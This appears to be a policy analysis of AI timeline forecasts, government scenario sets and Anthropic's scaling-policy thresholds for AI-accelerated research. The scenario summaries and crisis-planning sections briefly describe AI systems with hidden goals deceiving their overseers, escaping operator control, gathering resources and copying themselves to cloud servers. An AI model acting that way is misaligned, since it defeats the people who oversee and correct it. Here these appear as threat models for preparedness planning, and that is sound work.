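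months until coding is automated = doubling time × log2((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated the present uplift at 2, from studies and staff surveys that disagreed widely. He put the uplift of an automated coder at 20 and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. The same growth takes 15 months if the doubling time is 3.5 months, about what Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, and 34 months if it is eight months.

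| Present uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18 months | 26 months | 42 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months | 34 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months | 21 months |

The final uplift matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full model, adds less than four months. A planner who wants to narrow the range should therefore measure how fast uplift is growing, for example by repeating the same study every six months.

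The team also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date as the methods based on uplift and time horizons. He took the agreement as a reason for more confidence, but it justifies only a little, because he had guessed the parameters for all three methods himself, and the team accepts that existing views may have unconsciously influenced the guesses. His colleagues also disagreed with him. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of an automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

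### Back to 2027

On 10 November 2026 the project published an update whose full title includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario.

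All the members who signed the update now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The signatories also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

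The team tried several ways of turning the 1.7 into a date. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the uplift reported by staff gave mid-2028. Another method used only the simulated futures from the project's model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In half of these, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. But fewer than 4% of all the simulated futures had reached that speed by then, even with Kokotajlo's settings. This could mean that the world is on one of the model's rare fast paths, or that the model is wrong, in which case the selected futures are a poor guide to what happens next. The team was looking for the mistake and had reached no strong conclusion.

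The evidence behind the update is also thin in places. Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report, and on a similar measure OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli doubts METR's findings after first endorsing them. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers far more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive, and that this could explain much of the speed-up. By one estimate, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 even if AI helped no more than before. Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much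 later often think that AI will be held up outside the laboratory, for instance by slow data collection in other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence on that.

Since August the project's forecasts have been conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", meaning that AI develops as fast as technology allows. Some members had already made that assumption and others had not. To get an unconditional probability, a planner also has to estimate how likely governments or companies are to intervene. If a superhuman researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The team is urging an industry-wide pause, and if one happens, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

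The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival allows, or if it has no fallback for a later one. Someone who had planned around the project's median forecasts would have relaxed in December 2025 and hurried again by April 2026, while someone who had prepared for the whole range would have had less to change.

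### Using the story without its date

Because AI 2027 describes events in order and attaches numbers to many of them, people can check how fast the world is moving relative to the story. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. The August update raised this to between 70% and 90%. The calculation divides the story's elapsed time by the pace:

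real months = months in the story / pace

AI 2027 begins in April 2025 and has coding automated around the start of 2027 and superintelligence arriving at the end of that year. At 65% of that pace, coding would be automated at the end of 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. At 75%, the dates would be August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so in February they moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

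The pace varied widely by measure. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the project's 2025 model, but at 66% when compared with the faulty graph the project originally shared. Naam criticizes both the scenario and METR's chart for running far ahead of what agents do in real research.

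The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that AI's speed-up of research, which drives the whole scenario, had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data centres accounted for most of the 65%. Part of this gap arose because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By November the team thought AI's contribution to progress was ahead of the scenario. Anyone using the scenario to estimate the speed of AI progress should therefore look at each cause separately and give most weight to the one that drives the next stage.

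AI 2027 differs from actual events in some ways that a faster or slower timeline would not explain. Its chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well. In the next chapter, the Chinese government concentrates its AI effort in a national project, but by August the team had seen no sign of this.

Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted AI that reasons in written steps, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Kokotajlo and colleagues grade it as surprisingly successful although it got many things wrong. For example, it predicted that AI would make propaganda far more powerful, which seems to have been a mistake. Kokotajlo says he wrote it almost entirely from intuition, so its success is some evidence for his judgement but little for the project's models. It is also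 only one essay, and people remember the forecasts that turned out well.

Scenarios can also help test policies. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the AI Futures Project published in October 2025, Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo call for stress-testing proposals against concrete scenarios. Suppose a law requires outside experts to examine every AI model before its public release. In AI 2027, the most dangerous systems work inside the company for months before customers can use them, so the law would apply too late. Its drafters could have it apply from the moment a company uses a model for its own research. Someone who expects such systems much later than 2027 can accept this criticism, because the law would have the same gap in 2035.

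The story's intervals are also useful for planning. About a year passes between automated coding and superintelligence, so preparation for an emergency measure that takes 18 months would have to begin at least six months before coding is automated. At 65% of the story's pace, the interval would be about 18 months, and preparation could begin when coding is automated and finish just in time. The planner can then choose an earlier sign to act on, such as a certain level of coding uplift, without choosing a year.

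The project's tabletop exercise picks up the story in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it, because the team considers this the last point at which its predictions feel anywhere close to robust. From there, 8 to 14 players decide what happens. Every game has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have included a world war. A measure that helps only in the published ending would do badly across these games.

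### The case for AI as a normal technology

Planners can't use AI 2027 to test a policy against a future in which AI changes the world slowly. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes such a future and was also published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think policy should make society resilient to many kinds of harm, and they warn against drastic measures based on the prospect of superintelligence, such as concentrating AI in a few hands. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian in January 2026 that AI would need many more practical skills for something like AI 2027 to happen, and that real-world inertia would delay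 any complete change in society.

The strongest reply is that the early part of AI 2027 needs hardly any of this adoption. Its feedback loop runs inside one company, whose staff are eager to use every new model and can do so immediately. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not hold it up, though a shortage of computing power or of data from the outside world might. "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology", which Alexander wrote for the project in July 2025, gives a longer reply. The November evidence is only partly relevant to this disagreement. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI research, which supports the project's argument, but the resulting systems may still not quickly master work that depends on slow contact with the world.

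In November 2025 people from both camps published a joint article in Asterisk magazine on where they agreed. They wrote that AI will behave like a normal technology until much stronger general AI exists, and that such AI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. Both camps expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and neither thought researchers had solved how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should learn to detect one. A government can support transparency rules, outside audits and its own technical staff on either view. It needs them early, because otherwise it would have to rely on the companies to find out which view is right.

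## The UK's AI scenarios and ways of choosing measures from them

AI 2027 follows one path in detail, so a policy that works on that path may still fail if AI advances slowly. British civil servants can instead test a policy against the five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published in June 2026. The report replaced a first set of scenarios that GO-Science, which gives the government scientific advice, prepared in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November.

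### From 27 questions to five futures

More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed to the first set, according to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The team started with 27 open questions, such as how far AI would improve itself and whether the public could freely download the best models. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties, factors that strongly affect the future of AI but that nobody can yet settle: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics.

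For each uncertainty, the team described two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, the extremes were AI that only responded to requests and was overseen by people, and AI that set its own goals, improved itself and acted in the physical world. The team cut the 32 combinations to 13 by comparing outcomes in pairs, and experts then voted for the final five. There are 40 possible pairs, and rejecting one removes eight combinations, because each of the other three uncertainties has two possible outcomes. A few judgements about what is plausible can therefore rule out most of the combinations.

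For the 2026 set, the team adapted four of the old scenarios, wrote a new one and revised the evidence behind all five. It added the effect on jobs as a sixth uncertainty and grouped the scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

The lowest level of capability also rose between the two sets. In the 2023 set, the lowest outcome for 2030 was AI that could only answer requests. AI had passed that level by June 2026, when agents were already carrying out long tasks with little supervision. In the new set, the lowest capability score is for AI that writes nearly all code.

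| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores run from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) and are rough. GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in its main text and a 2 in an annex.

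In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short. People remain better than AI at open-ended work such as setting goals and negotiating. Firms restrict what AI may do on its own because they worry about liability, errors and public opposition. Job losses are mostly among junior staff. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly catch up with companies' closed ones. This helps small firms, but also criminals, who can automate hacking campaigns lasting weeks. Occasionally an AI system escapes its operators' control and gathers resources.

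In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. Law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, new jobs appear, and allied countries agree on safety standards after some dangerous incidents. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but from 2029 firms use it to replace staff. Only half the displaced workers find new jobs. Two American companies run the leading systems, so a large share of the profit leaves the UK, and people who have lost income spend less, which cancels almost all the growth AI should have brought.

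The Take-Off scenario resembles AI 2027. AI automates its own development and, from 2029, outperforms experts at nearly all mental work. The United States and China race each other and neglect safety. The leading system has picked up hidden goals in training, deceives the people who check it and already controls critical systems.

In two pairs of scenarios, AI is equally capable but the labour markets are very different. In one pair, job displacement is rated 1 in Slow Burn and 3 in Open Frontier. In the other, it is rated 2 in Augmented Growth and 4 in Transformation Economy. An employment ministry could therefore know exactly when AI would reach a given ability and still not know how many people would lose their jobs.

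### No probabilities and no British response

GO-Science gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios because it does not think calculation can determine them. Likelihoods would also be hard to assign because the scenarios overlap, and GO-Science expects the real future to combine elements of several or to move from one to another. Probabilities that add up to 100% need mutually exclusive outcomes. A department that wants probabilities could still assign them to the three paths of progress, which do not overlap.

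The scenarios also contain no new UK government policy. A department could not use a scenario that already had a new British AI regulator to find out what such a regulator would change. As a result, all five are harsher than the likely future, and GO-Science admitted in the first set that it was implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030. It also deliberately left mostly favourable futures out of that set. Augmented Growth partly corrects this, but it does not clearly exclude new UK policy, because the allies that agree on safety standards in it include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs. A British proposal for such standards would seem pointless in that scenario because they already exist.

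GO-Science recommends three exercises. In a stress test, officials ask how a policy would perform in each scenario and what they would have to change. In backcasting, they describe the future they want and work back from it to the steps needed now. In the third exercise, they add a shock. For example, the safety checks that governments and AI companies agreed on might stop working because nobody can test a general system in all its possible uses.

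The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its planning. It assumed AI would be highly capable, reasoning that the important question was how the health system would use it, and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This made the exercise more manageable but gave no weight to slow progress. A health service that trained fewer staff because it expected AI to do their work would be worst off in one of the two scenarios the department dropped.

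### Twenty measures for Europe

A stress test examines one policy at a time, but the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used scenarios to choose among many. CFG listed 25 factors, kept nine that seemed as independent of each other as possible, and defined each so that it would be either true or false by a certain time. Automated AI research, for instance, counts as true once agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. Of the 512 possible combinations, CFG discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It considered adding likelihoods but decided that readers would gain more from taking each future seriously.

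CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios year by year, each with two endings. In Plateau, AI stops improving much and becomes a set of useful, narrow tools. In Big AI, a few companies control very capable agents. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete for a decisive advantage. In Diplomacy, an accident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to negotiate. In Takeoff, AI automates its own development.

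For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, seven staff members separately rated more than forty measures that the EU or its member states could take. They scored each measure's urgency, political feasibility and difficulty from 1 to 3, and noted the scenarios in which it would help or do harm. Each rater also stated their confidence in each measure and picked a top ten. CFG kept the twenty measures that did well across all five scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. If three or more raters saw serious drawbacks in some scenario, CFG marked the measure as controversial but did not necessarily drop it.

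It considers six measures very urgent: a single European capital market, AI experts in government at close to industry pay, zones where data centres get permits faster, AI-based cyber defence, research that makes models harder to misuse, and basic research on AI safety. Even a listed measure's value can vary a good deal between scenarios. Partnerships with countries such as Japan, Canada and the UK are essential in Arms Race, because they would make each partner harder to isolate, but only moderately useful in Takeoff, where AI would advance faster than diplomacy.

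A list like this can easily confirm what its makers already wanted. CFG took its candidates mainly from its own earlier research. One of the twenty is a "CERN for AI", a large public research institute modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which CFG had been calling for since October 2024, well before it published the scenarios. CFG also chose the futures and assessed the measures itself. Some of its choices of futures favour certain measures. It did not think a future with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse was unlikely, but left such futures out because misuse mattered more to policymakers. This makes research against misuse look more necessary than it would in a balanced set.

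The measures' place on the list therefore adds little to the case for them. They may still be good, since people may have wanted them because they are useful in many circumstances. The test would be more convincing if outsiders proposed some of the measures and did the rating, and if CFG reported which of its own favourites failed. CFG replies that the scores are indicative judgements, that the list is not complete, and that it will update the analysis.

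Rating measures one by one also misses how they depend on each other. CFG warns against picking single items from the list because they work as a system. The public institute, for example, needs the computing power that the special zones would provide. But CFG concedes that its ratings don't capture these dependencies. A measure that works only if governments also adopt several others is much less robust than its own rating suggests, because any of the others could fail to pass. Raters gave the capital market the lowest mark for political feasibility.

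### From crises to what a government must be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues start from crises instead of policies. They object to the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for the top of the list. An influenza pandemic headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations for it did not account for a disease like COVID-19, which people spread before they have symptoms. The national assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000.

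A government can check whether it could handle a given crisis without knowing when the crisis will happen. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice if this happened today, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let it order the cloud company to shut the machines down. Armed forces and emergency agencies have long planned this way and call it capability-based planning. A capability here is an action paired with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. The researchers listed 65 capabilities.

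Their crises fall into four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyber attacks. Within each class, three two-way distinctions define eight kinds of crisis. For loss of control, the distinctions are whether a few actors or many have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. If several published scenarios fitted one kind, the researchers chose the most severe. Four classes of eight would make 32 scenarios, but the library has only 28 or 29 (the paper gives both numbers).

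A rater then takes one capability and one scenario and answers three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates:

- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, the rater leaves the rest blank.
- *Deployable*: could a competent government put it together in time, without having prepared for it?
- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?

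Raters then score each measure from 1 to 3 on two scales. Effectiveness runs from no noticeable difference (1) to changing the course of the crisis (3). Externalities measure the harm done by the action itself, from only money and effort (1) to damage that lasts for years or hits people who were in little danger (3). The scales are separate because a combined score could make a measure that works but does great damage look the same as one that does a little good and little harm. Raters also record the earliest moment in the scenario when the need exists, a well-meaning government would agree to act, and the action can reach its target. They score the effects as if the government acted then.

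A decision rule turns these ratings into priorities by setting conditions. A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets those conditions. The last two columns below show the results of applying the rules to invented ratings for one scenario of the highest severity. In that scenario, cutting off a rogue model's computing power is rated necessary, with effectiveness 3 and externalities 2. Naming a lead agency in advance is rated helpful but replaceable, with effectiveness 2 and externalities 1.

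| Rule | A capability counts if it is | Cut off computing power | Named lead agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | yes | yes |
| Decisive-only | effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | yes | no |
| Do-no-harm | effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | no | yes |
| Load-bearing | necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | yes | no |
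| Worst-case | the same as load-bearing, in the most severe scenarios only | yes | no |

A government that changes its mind about how much collateral harm it accepts can switch rules without rating anything again.

### What the pilot found

The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most rules. Under the decisive-only rule, containing models already in use came first, with nine of the library's 28 scenarios (32%) against one (4%) for mobilising institutions. A second rater who disagreed on two or three scenarios could change these shares noticeably. Only seven scenarios were severe enough to count under the worst-case rule.

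The ratings suggest that governments would struggle to improvise. All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation before the crisis. The gap between what a scenario called for and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyber attacks, where existing institutions could meet some of the need. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government with 11 of them might be hardly better off than one with none. That would weaken the case for buying capabilities one at a time from the top of a ranking.

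Doing this properly takes a lot of work. Sixty-five capabilities and 28 scenarios make 1,820 pairs, each needing up to five judgements, so a single rater could have to make up to 9,100. The researchers tried having language models do some of the rating and think this could help, once someone has checked the results against experts' ratings. They treat their own ranking as tentative and offer it as a demonstration. The most reliable lesson so far may be the simplest, that governments should name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis now and find out which companies and foreign regulators they would have to call, neither of which costs much.

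### Choosing priorities without probabilities

Mengesha and colleagues give all scenarios equal weight, so the choice of scenarios takes the place of probabilities, as it did in the water agency's sample. A capability that helps only against loss of control can score the same as one that helps only against biological attacks, even if a government considers one of these crises three times as likely as the other. They acknowledge that equal weights are "a stance and not neutrality". They say anyone can add weights, but that doing so brings back the predictions the method was meant to avoid.

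Their other answer, that the ranking hardly depends on the rule, helps a government that cannot agree on how much risk to accept, but not one that cannot agree on likelihoods. The five rules define success differently, but all except the worst-case rule give the same scenarios the same weights, so their agreement shows little about how the ranking would change if some crises were much likelier than others. Ranking the capabilities separately within each class of threat, as the researchers also did, is a better check. A capability that beats another in all four classes beats it however a government weighs the classes. With enough ratings, this would identify the priorities that don't depend on probabilities and leave fewer to debate.

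The name "no-regret" is also too strong. Regret, as the water planners used the term, includes money wasted on preparations that turn out to be unnecessary. This rule covers only scenarios in which a crisis has already happened, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the capability. The researchers compared their library with the UK's five futures and found that every crisis could occur in at least two of them, but only 14% of the library was compatible with Slow Burn. In that future, most of the preparation would go unused. The researchers accept that their ratings give an order of priority but not a way to divide a government's budget.

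A measure may also help in every scenario but be achievable in only a few. In 2023 GO-Science called stronger international collaboration a "low regret" aim because it would make all five futures easier to manage. But in four of them, global cooperation scored only 1 or 2 out of 5. Planners could rate a measure's chance of success in each scenario separately from how much it would help, as CFG partly does with its score for political feasibility.

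### The year 2030 is still a date

The scenarios all include dates but not probabilities. In four of the five UK futures, progress slows or AI begins to transform the economy only after 2028. Even in Take-Off, AI outperforms experts from 2029. The AI Futures Project's November update, however, treats AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 as a real possibility. A department whose plan passes all five stress tests has not tested it against AI that capable arriving that early.

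The middle path may also be slow. In the two scenarios where progress "continues", AI completes tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer by 2030. METR's trend for software reaches that length in 2027 or 2028, depending on the doubling time. GO-Science points out that METR measures neat tasks with a clear right answer, so its results are not direct evidence about messier work, and that the scenarios do not simply extend any one benchmark. That is a fair reason for caution about office work in general, but for software, planners should probably treat the middle path as the slower side of what the trend suggests.

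The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a simpler set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) covers only what AI will be able to do, leaving out politics and jobs. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and the paper scores AI in each on nine abilities, from language to robotics. It assigns no probabilities, because the experts consulted had little confidence in any prediction and the evidence up to October 2025 did not rule out any of the four. The stall scenario is no longer possible as written, because it has AI stopping at roughly its late-2025 level and METR's time horizon had risen about fivefold by May 2026, though progress could still stall at a higher level.

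CFG's Plateau scenario has the same problem. In it, progress flattens by late 2026, but METR estimates that progress at Anthropic was speeding up then. CFG had expected something like this, noting that the likely course of AI can change substantially in even a month or two.

The OECD, CFG and UK scenario sets all include a future in which AI progress slows or stalls and one in which it takes off. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper and advised on the other two sets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been developed independently.

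GO-Science handles the uncertainty about dates by describing outcomes for 2030 in broad terms, which should age more slowly than details about particular models, and by adding an outlook to 2040 for each scenario. In the outlook for Slow Burn, it warns that a slowdown could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough later. It also tells departments to work out what to measure to know which future is arriving. They could use the scenarios' capability descriptions. On the slow path, AI completes software tasks that take people days. On the middle path, it completes tasks that take people a month or more, and on the fast path it can pursue goals over any length of time. A department could prepare its responses for the middle path and start them when agents reliably finish month-long projects, in whatever year that happens.

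Mengesha and colleagues avoid the end year by asking what a government could do if the crisis came today. But their method can't be used to decide when to pay for a capability that can wait, which they call both a deliberate choice and a real limit. They would have governments review the library whenever agreed warning signs appear. AI companies have gone further in one respect, by publishing if-then commitments that name the AI abilities at which they will take new precautions. The researchers point out that these commitments don't specify the state's part, including who checks whether a company has crossed its own threshold and who can compel it to act.

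## Safety commitments triggered by what AI can do

An if-then commitment names an ability and the safeguards a developer must have in place once its AI has that ability. For example, a developer might commit to filtering a model's answers and protecting the model against theft if it can help a science graduate make a biological weapon. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such a commitment settles who acts and how without predicting when the AI will have the ability. The first proponents of these commitments had governments in mind, but AI companies adopted them voluntarily.

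Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Language models were essentially chat programs then, but by February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions. Anthropic describes the policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not exist when the company wrote it. A plan based on dates would have had to predict when each of those abilities would arrive.

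### What the company promises

Early commitments of this kind set strict conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and divided the safeguards into two lists. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, followed by more demanding safeguards for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace.

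The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic thinks the industry should be able to argue convincingly that neither hackers working for a powerful state nor any employee, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse such a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, test its models systematically for dangerous goals, and get better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so.

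Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match them or wait until it can. In the more likely situation, where rivals are close behind and some are careless, it remains free to pause but has not promised to. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about this than to keep commitments the company would break, though it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. I agree that honesty is better, but a government can't count on a company to stop at its own threshold, so it needs a plan in case the company doesn't.

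### Defining "twice as fast"

Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development in October 2024 and has struggled to define it since. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold then in force, but Anthropic (2026) admits that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This was a sensible way to handle an unclear threshold, because the report, a safeguard that takes relatively little work, no longer had to wait for a decision about the threshold.

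Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- The company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That must also be twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.
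- It must be plausible that automation, and not extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, a company triples its computing power in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years' growth, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

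Doubling the rate of progress also requires researchers to become much more than twice as productive, because research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on their time. In a July note, METR staff (2026) guessed that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive, which could happen within about a year. They also explained that the amount of code written is a poor measure of productivity, because AI may write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function, and may produce some code more than 20 times faster that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

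Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress, not productivity, and in July it revised the threshold again. It decided that the threshold would not be met if something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed progress, even if progress were still far faster than it would be without AI, because the trend might then continue without accelerating. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

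### Met on expectation

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. It expressed less certainty in the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking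 it had not.

METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work by October. Over about 11 weeks, it examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. It estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, which led the AI 2027 team to change its forecasts. The estimate drew partly on a benchmark index that had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

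Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls and interviews, people using the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). If the July guess of 3.5 was about right, a true factor of 12 should have more than doubled the pace of progress. The staff were probably overestimating, or something other than their own productivity was holding the work back. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a small staff survey was weak evidence, and that the company had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before it could replace researchers.

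Anthropic's position changed quickly across three versions of its share prospectus. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

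It makes sense to count expected progress because any measured rate is out of date. Suppose the true speed of progress rises steadily from its normal level to three times that level over two years. It passes double speed after 12 months, but a company that measures its average speed over the previous year will not see a doubling until month 18. The data can also be too noisy to settle the matter, as Anthropic's were. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is compatible with being well short of the threshold or far past it. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra read METR's findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI's abilities as a whole, which may be improving more slowly.

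The drawback is that the trigger now depends on a forecast, which if-then commitments were supposed to avoid. Two people with the same data but different timelines could disagree by years about when Anthropic "expects" a doubling. The policy sets no minimum probability and no limit on how far ahead to look. Read literally, it would have let someone certain in 2025 that AI would double the pace of research by 2028 declare the threshold met three years early. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not reveal which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Outsiders can't check the forecast either, because Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models that METR had seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

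Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help others go faster. He also promised a report on how the company was doing against its policy. The concern about helping others is serious, but it applies much less to publishing a probability alone than to describing training methods.

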